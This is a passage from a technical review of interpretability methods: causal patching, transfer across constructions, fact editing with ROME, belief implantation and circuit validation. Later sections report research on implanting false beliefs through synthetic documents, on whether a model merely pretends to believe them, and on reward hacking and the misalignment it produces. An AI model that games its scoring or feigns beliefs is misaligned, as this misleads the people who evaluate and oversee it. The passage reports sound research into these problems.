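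A map with this freedom might be impossible to learn in practice, so they tested this by training small invertible neural networks as φ. In a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on hierarchical equality. They also tested indirect object identification on Pythia, a series of open language models, with prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The causal model had one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

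The flexible maps reached near-perfect IIA in Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the largest map achieved near-perfect alignment throughout training. In small networks trained to compute one of two equivalent formulas, flexible maps gave both formulas near-perfect scores.

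Linear maps discriminated better, since for the largest Pythia model their IIA rose roughly with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues see this as some support for linear representations, but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so restricting the map to linear functions does not fully prevent it from learning the task.

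The high scores came from test sentences that were absent from the training data, so ordinary held-out testing did not expose the problem. But the training and test sentences used the same names. When the researchers used different names in each set, the flexible map failed in the random network. It still worked perfectly in the fully trained model, where the linear map did reasonably well.

The best reason to judge an alignment by how well it transfers is that a map can keep working on new names if it locates something the network computes for any pair of names, but not if it has only memorised what the states for "Juana" and "Kristi" look like. The test data therefore has to differ from the training data in any feature that a memorising map could exploit, and a new selection of similar sentences may not be enough.

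Success on new names is not conclusive, however. A large map could learn to compare names by itself, using features that a trained model has for all names, and then write in the state that produces the right answer. Transfer to new uses would be harder to achieve this way. If a researcher trains the map on one question and keeps it fixed for another with a different kind of answer, it hasn't been trained on which states produce the new answers. A change is likely to give the right result for both questions only if it affects something they both depend on. Sutter and colleagues tested only one use for each network.

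### Transfer from one grammatical construction to another

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) came closer to such a test. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before it. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The same relation occurs in questions ("Who did the man like?"), clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and several other constructions, and many linguistic theories treat it as one underlying mechanism.

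A language model that follows the relation should expect a full stop after "I know who the man liked", but an object such as "him" after "I know that the man liked". The researchers used one-dimensional DAS on Pythia models to find a direction that carries the difference, with seven constructions in all. They measured the effect of an edit by how far it moved the odds between the two continuations:

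ODDS = log( P(him)/P(.) before the edit ) + log( P(.)/P(him) after the edit )

If "him" was four times as likely as the full stop before the edit, and the full stop is four times as likely as "him" afterwards, the result is log 16, or about 2.8.

In the first experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained the direction on all but one construction and tested it on the one left out. They also varied whether the filler was animate ("who") or inanimate ("what"). The table shows the average ODDS their regression implies for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, for edits at the filler and at the final verb.

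| Test sentences | Edit at the filler | Edit at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction left out, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction in training, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Construction left out, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, the direction worked almost as well on a construction it had never been trained on, but at the filler it lost half of its effect. The model may therefore represent different fillers partly in separate ways and convert them to a more shared form by the time it predicts the next word.

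The direction is also most likely to push the output directly at the verb, because the model is about to choose the next word there. Two controls address this. One compares verbs with and without objects, such as "liked" and "ran", so the likely continuations are again "him" and a full stop, but there is no filler. The other uses subject-verb agreement ("is" or "are"), which also spans several words. The direction had significantly less effect on both controls than on the held-out constructions. Other constructions also transferred well to pseudo-clefts such as "Who the man liked was …", where the word "was" marks the gap rather than a full stop.

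The large effect of animacy doesn't fit a single abstract variable. Whether the filler is a person or a thing makes no difference to the grammatical relation, yet changing it reduced the effect at the verb far more than changing the construction did. The learned direction must also carry information about the kind of filler.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a direction on one construction at a time. Directions trained on some constructions, called good "sources", worked on many others, while good "sinks" were constructions on which directions trained elsewhere worked well. Rarer constructions tended to be sinks. Pseudo-clefts, for example, occurred only six times in a corpus of 16,622 sentences. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that there are too few examples for the model to develop a separate mechanism for these, so it reuses what it learned for similar, more common ones.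 But the most common construction, the relative clause, was a poor source, and topicalization ("Actually, the boy, the man liked") was rare but not a good sink. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the others. This explanation is plausible, but they gave it after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to test it.

Transfer to longer sentences was also limited. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", directions from single-clause sentences worked up to "nurse", lost their effect around "said", and recovered some of it by "liked". If the model kept a single, unchanged variable for a filler whose gap has not yet appeared, the effect should have lasted through the middle of the sentence.

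Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated part of the study on a much smaller model, a GPT-2-sized network trained on about 100 million words of the kind of English that children encounter. On questions, a direction learned from questions had an ODDS of 10.6, and one learned from topicalization had an ODDS of 7.8, or 74% as much. On topicalization, the direction learned from topicalization had an ODDS of 9.8, and the one learned from questions had 6.2, or 63% as much. They had predicted better transfer from questions, the more common construction, to topicalization, but found the opposite, although the difference disappeared with further training. Their results suggest that the two constructions share part of a mechanism and that each also has a part of its own.

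### A transfer test with rules set in advance

Researchers had some choice over layers, positions and comparisons in all these studies, and both filler-gap studies reported the largest effect across layers, which tends to favour success. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, removed most of that choice. Shan tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents an operation in a form that carries over from one set of symbols to another. The operations were "next", "previous" and reflection, which maps each item to its counterpart from the other end. The symbol sets were the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the sixteen four-digit binary strings.

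For each item x in one set, Shan subtracted the model's activations when it applied operation A from those when it applied operation B. The difference was then added while the model applied A to an item in another set:

h(A, x + 5) ← h(A, x + 5) + [ h(B, x) − h(A, x) ]

The shift by 5 wraps around at 16. With x = 3, the edit takes the difference between "previous" and "next" from prompts about the number 3 and applies it to the letter i, which is item 8. If the operation transfers, the model's answer should move from j, the letter after i, towards h, the letter before it. Carrying over the source answer would not produce h, because the answers for 3 are 2 and 4, which correspond to c and e.

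Shan fixed 36 candidates in advance by combining two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six ordered pairs of operations. Each candidate had to outperform a difference taken from the wrong operations and 32 random directions of equal norm. Shan tested every candidate in two rounds, using the first to choose the layers and running the second on new prompts that had been inaccessible until then.

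In the first round, 12 candidates qualified for measurement and 5 passed. In the second, 6 qualified and 3 passed. The only candidate to pass both was the change from "next" to "previous" between integers and letters, with one of the two wordings. After correction for the 36 candidates, its p-value was 0.007. Shan repeated the test on this candidate with different software and got the same numbers, which makes a coding error less likely but is not evidence about other models.

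One of the 36 candidates succeeded, but most of the others were not failures of transfer, because the model made too many mistakes on the tasks themselves for them to reach the causal test. It is more informative that the opposite change, from "previous" to "next", did not pass both rounds. If the model stored the operation along one direction that both sets share, adding the difference should turn "next" into "previous" and subtracting it should do the reverse.

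## Facts and concepts trained in through one task

The interventions described so far change activations during a single run, so they test variables the network already has. Researchers can also train a new fact or concept into the weights using one kind of prompt, then test whether the network uses it in ways the training did not cover.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the best-known method for editing a single fact. ROME treats an MLP as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key is k, the activations of the MLP's neurons. The MLP multiplies k by its output matrix W to get the value, Wk, which it adds to the residual stream.

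Suppose a researcher wants a model to place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the steps. The researcher records k at the last token of the university's name, then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model say "Sweden" when v* replaces the MLP's output. The last step changes W so that it maps k to v*:

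ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps to limit the effect on other facts. If we leave C out, the edit changes the output for some other key k′ by

(v* − Wk)(k·k′) / (k·k)

A key at right angles to k keeps its old value, while a key of the same length as k and with a cosine of 0.8 to it receives 80% of the change.

Success on the edited sentence is weak evidence that the model now represents the university as being in Sweden, because the researcher chose v* to produce the word "Sweden". The edit may have changed the weights only in a way that makes the model output that word. Rewording the question doesn't rule this out, because the answer is still "Sweden". A better test would be to ask the model which currency the university's students use.

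Tests on the edited sentence alone can also miss large differences between edits. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied ROME at different layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On the edited sentence, the model preferred the new answer in 100% of cases after edits at layer 5 and 94% after edits at layer 20. But on another set of facts, accuracy on reworded questions was 92.5% for layer 5 and only 31.7% for layer 20. They suggest that a new wording changes the key more in later layers, so the edited weights no longer respond to it.

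### Where a fact is and where an edit works

The original ROME study found that edits worked best in the middle layers, where causal tracing had located the facts, and took this as confirmation that the model stored them there. Causal tracing is a form of patching that adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer predicts the right answer, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

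Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the claim on each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If editing works because it changes the stored fact, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts that tracing locates there. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

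The figure is low partly because there was little variation to explain, since the average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures, including success on reworded prompts. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so, and that editing a different layer overrides what those layers supply. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control an answer, but not that the model stored the fact there.

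### Tests of implied facts

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests how editing one fact in a model affects its answers about related facts. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings, and name Carminowe when asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). It should also name Carminowe as a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson", still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling, and give the same answer as before about Prince's mother.

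Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the edited sentence and questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, ROME and two similar methods had an average accuracy of only 38–66% across models and sets of facts. Accuracy was always at least 86.8% when the question used another name for the subject, but much lower on most of the other tests. In a sample of ROME's failures, the model gave the old answer in only about 20–27% of cases. More often it said something like "unknown" or gave a new wrong answer, so the old fact had not simply survived.

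*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits to a model's facts carry over to questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the facts edited with ROME but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of the original versions correctly. Letting the edited model write out intermediate steps raised its accuracy to 19.9%, although this had not helped the unedited model. A plausible reason is that once the edited model has written "Rishi Sunak", it can read the name as ordinary text.

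### A missing variable or a missed route

These failures have two possible explanations. The model may have no variable that both questions share, and instead store the prime minister's name and the prime minister's spouse separately. Or it may have such a variable, but the edit changed only the path from the question to the stated answer.

Cohen and colleagues have some evidence for the second. When they left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than with ROME. The model could evidently draw many of the implications, though a fact in the prompt may reach later components differently from a stored one.

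The order of the steps also matters. Suppose ROME edits a model to place the Burj Khalifa in Spain, and the model is then asked which country the world's tallest building is in. The question doesn't name the building, so the model has to identify it first. If it does so only after layer 5, an edit at layer 5 never receives the key for "Burj Khalifa". *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) similarly reports that two-step questions in GPT-2 Large draw on MLPs in layers 17 to 22, well after the early layers that standard edits target.

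He and colleagues tried to cover more routes by writing the same fact into several layers. The table shows percent accuracy on two-step questions and the share of similar facts that the edit left intact.

| Layers edited | Edited fact is the first step | Edited fact is the second step | Similar facts intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

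The single-layer results fit the explanation about order, because early edits worked better for first steps and late edits for second steps. The gain from six copies is less convincing because it came entirely from questions where the edited fact is the second step, and the right answer to those questions is the word the edit had trained the model to output. Only 17% of similar facts remained intact, so the model was evidently producing such words in many places where they were wrong.

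The best evidence for a missed route comes from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), which tests questions that end at a new fact separately from questions that continue from it. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on new facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and the models recalled 97–100% of them. When the new fact was the answer to a two-step question, they were right 81–89% of the time. When they had to get from the new country to its head of state, accuracy was about 30%, compared with 51–54% on the same chains with the original facts. Many of the wrong answers were the new country itself, such as "Japan" instead of a head of state.

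Shi then examined the model's state at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. In Qwen2.5, this state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and only 38% after. Shi therefore replaced it with the original model's state when reading the new country's name in a neutral sentence. Making this swap during a single run raised accuracy to about 54%, from between 21% and 28%, while inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The later layers could still look up facts about a country, but fine-tuning had not put the new country in the state they use for the lookup.

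Shi also turned this result into a training method. An extra term in the training objective pulls the state at the phrase, h(phrase), towards the original model's state for the new country, e(country):

loss = |h(phrase) − e(country)|² / |e(country)|²

The training data contained no two-step questions, yet accuracy on them rose to 62–71%, above what the models achieved with their own facts. The training did include phrases much like the ones in the test questions, so the result is better evidence about the second step than about how widely the new citizenship had spread. But the second steps required different facts about the inserted entity, and a single state worked for them, as one would expect if they share a variable for that entity.

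### Beliefs implanted through documents

Another approach is to train on many texts that present the false fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

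One implanted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the claim, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted statements.

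| Method | Generality | Robustness | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Mostly passed | Failed | Mostly passed |
| AlphaEdit | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly passed | Mostly passed | Mostly passed |

Most of the exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. AlphaEdit may have been at a disadvantage, because each fact came with a detailed background story that the researchers had to split into single-sentence edits. The prompted models give a reason to be cautious about probes, because the probe classified their false facts as true even though the models stopped asserting them when challenged.

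In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, trained probes on all but one subject and tested them on the one left out. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents also used more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does.

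Passing so many tests is weaker evidence for one shared variable than it seems, because training on documents could easily change several variables. The documents come from a description that already includes some of the fact's implications, so the model may learn many of them separately. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them less varied, the models did as well on direct questions but worse on generality. Variety may help the model form one well-connected belief, or it may teach more of the implications separately. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could leave all documents about one implication out of the training and then test that implication.

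The model might also only be pretending to believe the implanted facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this is possible for implanted beliefs, as it is for a model's other apparent beliefs. Slocum and colleagues tested this explanation by telling an unedited model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on direct questions but, unlike the models trained on documents, did poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), training on documents paired with a statement of the fact in the prompt had an intermediate result, with beliefs that were stronger than with prompting alone but gave way under repeated objections.

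A belief can pass all these behavioural tests and still fail on a use they leave out. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training can start to behave badly in unrelated situations, but a prompt during training that calls the hacks acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it had learned to hack, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

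Models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did adopt those views after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more predictably than they can override an old one. The model's statements about reward hacking and its generalisation from hacking may therefore depend on different representations, but without an edit to the activations like the one in Shi's experiment, it is equally possible that a route was missed.

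### Invented objects learned by drawing or by describing

Models have already learned a great deal about real people and countries. To avoid this prior knowledge, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, invented 56 concepts, each a particular 3D object with a made-up name such as "brindolt". They taught these to BAGEL, a model that can both describe and draw images. Each of its 28 layers uses one set of weights for both tasks and another only for drawing.

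Some training runs taught the model only to draw an object from its name, and others only to name the object in a picture. The researchers then tested the model on the other task. For naming, the model chose among four names. For drawing, an image classifier had to pick the right object from 24 candidates. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Choosing the name | Drawing the object |
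|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 3.9 |
| Drawing | 52.0 | 65.3 |
| Describing | 98.9 | 36.0 |
| Describing, attention weights only | 98.4 | 7.8 |
| Describing, MLP weights only | 99.1 | 33.9 |

Learning transferred in both directions. Training on drawing gave about 36% of the gain in naming that direct training gave, and training on describing gave about 54% of the gain in drawing that direct training gave. The difference between these percentages is within the range of uncertainty.

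A harder naming test gave no list of names in the prompt. The researchers instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to eight names after "This is a". In the group they tested, models that had learned by describing were right 93.8% of the time, while those that had learned by drawing were right 14.1% of the time, the same as the untrained model and close to chance. Training on drawing teaches the model what to do when it reads "brindolt" but never rewards it for producing the word. The failure could therefore lie entirely in the last step from concept to word, so it doesn't settle whether the concept is shared. This pattern is the reverse of Shi's result, in which models could state fine-tuned facts but not use them.

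The attention-only result is better evidence that a binding was never shared, because those models named the objects almost perfectly but could barely draw them. Qiu and colleagues think attention had learned a shortcut from the picture to the name, which doesn't help when the model has only the name. The advantage of MLP weights was 52 percentage points in the first group of eight concepts and 22 in the six groups they tested afterwards. It appeared in all seven groups, but its size is uncertain.

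### The layer at which a concept enters

Qiu and colleagues then kept the concepts fixed and varied the layer at which they connected name and object. At a given layer, let t be the model's state when it reads the name and v its average state when it looks at pictures of the object. With every weight frozen, they changed the name's state to

t′ = t̄ + |t − t̄| · (v − v̄) / |v − v̄|

where t̄ and v̄ are averages over the concepts in a group. The edit keeps the distance of the name's state from the group average and turns it in the direction that distinguishes the object's pictures. A second version trained the weights until the name's state at that layer pointed in the right direction. Neither version included any training in drawing. The table shows how often the model then drew the right object, in percent.

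| Layer | Activation edit | Weight training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.3 | not tested |
| 3 | 52.8 | 60.2 |
| 7 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| 10 | 36.6 | 80.0 |
| 14 | 4.0 | 80.8 |
| 21 | 3.3 | 35.2 |
| 27 | 3.9 | 11.5 |

The edit at layer 7 is strong evidence that the two tasks share a representation of the object, because a direction taken from looking at pictures determined what the model drew. The control is also unusually good. In one group, the edit at layer 3 produced the right object 93% of the time, while an edit of the same size using another object's direction never did.

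By layer 14, the same kind of edit had no effect. Looking and drawing share the variable, but drawing uses the name's state from earlier layers. If the researchers had tested only layer 14, they might have concluded that the two tasks share nothing. Shi found a similar limit in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from the family BAGEL comes from, where inserting an entity worked in layers 2 to 10 and failed in late layers.

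Weight training seems to work at deeper layers, but the table lists the layer where the researchers measured the name's state. Training to change the state at layer 14 can also alter the weights of earlier layers, so the new information may enter well before layer 14. The activation edit changes only one layer, so it gives a cleaner estimate of where the model reads the concept when drawing.

Across 36 training set-ups, performance on the untrained task tended to be better when the names' states matched the pictures' states more closely in the middle layers (rank correlation 0.68). But similar representations were not enough by themselves. When the researchers trained for this match after the last layer, the match became perfect and drawing accuracy fell slightly, from 56% to 49%, probably because no layers remained to use it.

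Qiu and colleagues repeated the activation edit in three other models, which helped distinguish between the two explanations of failure. The edit worked in Janus-Pro, again only in the earlier layers, but not at any layer of Lumina-DiMOO or Omni-Diffusion. To check that the edit could work in those two models, they turned the made-up name towards the state for a real word, such as "elephant", instead of towards the pictures. Both models then drew the real thing far more often. Since editing the name could change the drawing, the likelier explanation is that these two models don't represent what they see in a form they can use for drawing.

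The two models that passed take in images through an encoder that represents what a picture shows, while the two that failed use codes designed for reconstructing the picture. Qiu and colleagues think this difference determines whether a model uses the same concept to interpret and generate images. But the four models also differ in size, training and how they generate images, so the researchers propose testing this explanation by training one design twice, once with each kind of encoder.

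## Networks whose computation is known in advance

For most of the models discussed so far, nobody could check a conclusion drawn from an edit against what the network computes. Researchers can do so when a network's design permits only one computation, by comparing the test's result with the design.

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) studied networks whose computation was known in advance, made of modules that exchange messages. They asked whether a module that receives a message combines it with other information or only passes on an answer that another module has already computed (a carried answer). The question comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it.

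### One question with three possible answers

Their main network is a language model with 6.9 million parameters. It reads records of who holds which object and where each person is, then answers questions such as "Where is the football?" The source module can read only the records of who holds what, and the receiver module, which gives the answer, can read only the records of where people are. The only connection between them is a message that every module receives.

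One input places Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. In a second input, the donor, Bill has the football instead. He and Wu run the network on the first input but replace the source's message with the one from the donor run. There are three possible results, where the subscript 1 marks the records of the first input and 2 those of the donor:

ignored: place₁(holder₁(football))
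relayed: place₂(holder₂(football))
combined: place₁(holder₂(football))

In a standard patch, the donor differs from the first input only in who holds the football. The two sets of locations are then the same, so the second and third expressions give the same answer. He and Wu therefore choose donors whose locations also differ.

| What the receiver does with the message | Standard donor: Bill is in the hospital | Three-answer donor: Bill is in the kitchen |
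|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | room | room |
| Passes on the donor's answer | hospital | kitchen |
| Combines it with its own records | hospital | hospital |

Huang and Wang's flag experiment used a standard donor, so an answer carried over from the donor would have been identical to a newly computed one.

### Calibration on relay and recombination

To check whether the test gives the right result, He and Wu built two kinds of small network. In the relay design, the part of the receiver that produces the answer receives only the source's message, so the source has to work out the answer. In the recombination design, the source sends information about the person, and the receiver looks that person up in its own records. Two networks of each kind answered every test question, and all four did much worse without the message. Replacing the message made the relay networks give the donor's answer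 and the recombination networks give the combined answer in all 4,096 cases.

These cases are easy because the architecture forces the computation. A harder pair of networks had the same architecture and starting weights and differed only in training data. In both networks, the source could read all the records. For one network, the researchers scrambled the receiver's copy of the relevant records during training, so only the source could work out the answer. On 512 new questions, the two networks answered 512 and 510 correctly, and both failed on most questions when the researchers removed the messages. A standard patch gave the donor's answer in all 512 cases in both networks. With three-answer donors, the network trained on scrambled records relayed and the other combined, each in all 512 cases.

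He and Wu confirmed these conclusions by changing the records of one module at a time. The relaying network's answer followed the source's copy in 1,168 of 1,171 trials and never followed the receiver's. The other network's answer followed the receiver's records every time.

Networks may also do some of both. When the researchers scrambled the records in only a quarter of the relevant training examples, four more networks learned to relay. Two of them almost always did so, but the other two gave the donor's answer in 428 to 482 of 512 cases and the combined answer in 17 to 44. In another design, one module could read every record and the output could draw on the workspace directly. These networks answered every question correctly, but replacing the broadcast changed none of 2,048 answers.

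### How the message changes the answer

The four main models answered 98% of the questions that required both kinds of record. After the researchers replaced one message, the models gave the combined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the edit. Relaying was unlikely here because the source had no direct access to people's locations. Four variants in which the source could read both kinds of record provide a more informative test, and they also gave the combined answer in 97% of cases.

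The message could affect the answer by changing the receiver's queries, which select the records it retrieves, or by changing the receiver's state directly. He and Wu tested the two routes by exchanging the message and the queries separately. The table shows how often the models gave the combined answer.

| | Original queries | Queries produced by the new message |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 0.4% | 97.2% |
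| New message | 0.4% | 97.2% |

Restoring the original queries cancelled the edit even though the new message was still present. Installing the new queries reproduced the edit without the new message. Each result held in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

Both tests are necessary because the two routes could interact. Suppose the effect were the product bq, where b is 0 for the original message and 1 for the new one, and q is 0 for the original queries and 1 for the new ones. Restoring the original queries would remove the effect, but installing the new queries with the original message would not produce it. The first test alone could therefore wrongly suggest that the queries produce the effect by themselves.

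The controls make it unlikely that a general disturbance of the queries explains the result. Random changes of equal size left 93–97% of the edit's effect in place. Installing only the queries from a second donor, in which a third person was given the football, produced the answer for that person in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 before.

The architecture favoured this mechanism because the main models' output head receives the retrieved words directly. He and Wu removed that connection in four more models, which then spread the retrieval over several steps. Of 547 changed answers, restoring the queries at the last step alone returned 487 to the original, while restoring them at three steps returned 546. A researcher who edited only the last step would have underestimated the role of retrieval.

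### One message for three receivers

He and Wu also trained two networks in which one source sends its message to three receivers. One receiver has records of people's locations, another of their colours and the third of their access rights. The same new holder therefore leads to a different answer at each receiver, much as replacing France with China changes the capital, language and continent.

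After one message was replaced, all three receivers gave their own correct combined answer in 84% of 1,024 cases, compared with 3% without the edit. The unedited networks got all three answers right in only 85% of cases, so the edit worked nearly as often as it could. In cases where a receiver's three possible outcomes were all different, the combined answer appeared 83% of the time for locations, 86% for colours and 90% for access rights.

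This example applies the report's central inference to a network whose connections are known. If the source had computed all three answers and put them in its message, it could also have changed every receiver at once, and with a standard donor each new answer would have matched the prediction. With the three-answer donors, however, none of the 1,024 cases reproduced the donor's set of answers, so the receivers must have used the message to select from their own records.

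But this result doesn't establish that the message contains a single variable for the holder. The researchers replaced the whole message, which is a long vector. The vector could contain the holder's identity three times, once for each receiver, and replacing it would then have changed three variables at once. Exchanging only parts of the message would help to test this. He and Wu did so in the main models, which have one receiver. Exchanging the word vectors produced the combined answer in 1,741 of 2,048 cases, while exchanging the rest of the message produced it in 41. Dividing the message the same way in the networks with three receivers could show whether any part changes one answer without the others.

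### When ablation misses a channel in use

In another experiment, He and Wu added a second connection between the source and the receiver. During training they set the message to zero in half of the examples, so the two networks learned to work with either connection. In testing, replacing the message with a donor's changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined one, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of equal size. Setting the message to zero lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512, which on its own would suggest that the networks hardly needed the message.

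Zeroing had so little effect because the networks had been trained to work despite that edit. Replacing the message with one from an unrelated input reduced correct answers by 96 and 84. Editing only the second route produced 171 and 123 combined answers, so both routes carried information about the holder.

A weak effect can therefore mean that an edit reached only one of several routes. In comparable networks without the second connection, replacing the message produced roughly 250 and 320 additional combined answers. The query test does not separate the routes either, because both affected the answer through the same retrieval step. Restoring the receiver's queries also cancelled edits to the second connection.

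### Programs compiled into transformers

Transformers with planted computations provide a similar check on other methods. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) started with programs that the tool Tracr had translated into transformer weights. They then trained new transformers to perform the same steps in known components and kept the other components from affecting the output. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), the resulting weights are closer than Tracr's to those of normally trained models, for which there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit.

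To score a proposed circuit, meaning the components and connections that supposedly perform a task, researchers usually keep the circuit, replace the signals from everything outside it, and measure how closely the output matches that of the whole network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score favours the better of two circuits of equal size, counting a circuit as better if it reproduced more of the network's answers on new prompts. They took the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks and made altered versions by exchanging some components for others.

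The table shows how often the score favoured the worse circuit when one of the pair was the known circuit.

| Replacement for signals outside the circuit | Average over ten networks | Worst network |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 2.9% | 9.3% |
| Average activations | 4.9% | 15.6% |
| Zeros | 30.6% | 77.2% |

In one network, scoring with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons, and the higher-ranked circuits reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the network's answers. The known circuits reproduced at least 97% of the answers, so a gap that large means the score ranked altered circuits above the true one.

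The comparison between the three replacements is not entirely fair, because Geng and colleagues also used activations from other prompts to decide which circuit was better. But that choice cannot explain a preference for circuits that fail on most prompts. Replacing activations with zeros can put the remaining components in a state that never occurs in normal operation, and a circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate that state. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong preferences that the researchers had selected for the test, which supports this explanation.

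Circuit searches can also miss connections that exist. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that missed connections account for 72–81% of the mistakes made by three search methods on InterpBench. A search's failure to find a connection between an edited variable and a use is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

A missing effect can also come from a mistake in the edit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes one in a toy network with known features. The steering code relied on each learned direction pointing the same way as the feature it matched, but one pointed the opposite way. The edit pushed the output into a range that the network sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Without knowing the true feature, the researchers might have concluded that the direction had no causal role.

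For some tasks, the correct internal state is known even though nobody planted it in the weights. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer predicts sequences that depend on two interacting agents, and probability theory gives the correct beliefs about each agent at every step. Replacing the transformer's beliefs with those from another sequence closed about 98% of the gap to the predictions for that sequence. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) used a related system with two hidden states to test for side effects. An intervention could bring the target state closer to its intended value while also changing the other state, and measuring only the target would miss that change.

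### Pretrained models with other routes open

Researchers cannot directly observe the true computation of a pretrained language model, but they can sometimes measure every relevant intervention. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. At a required success rate of 90%, GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer, while each of the other models needed two. Those five models differed only in their random starting point, yet at 95% some needed two heads and others three. The number of components that carry a variable thus depends partly on the researcher's threshold, and a result for one model may not hold for another that behaves almost identically.

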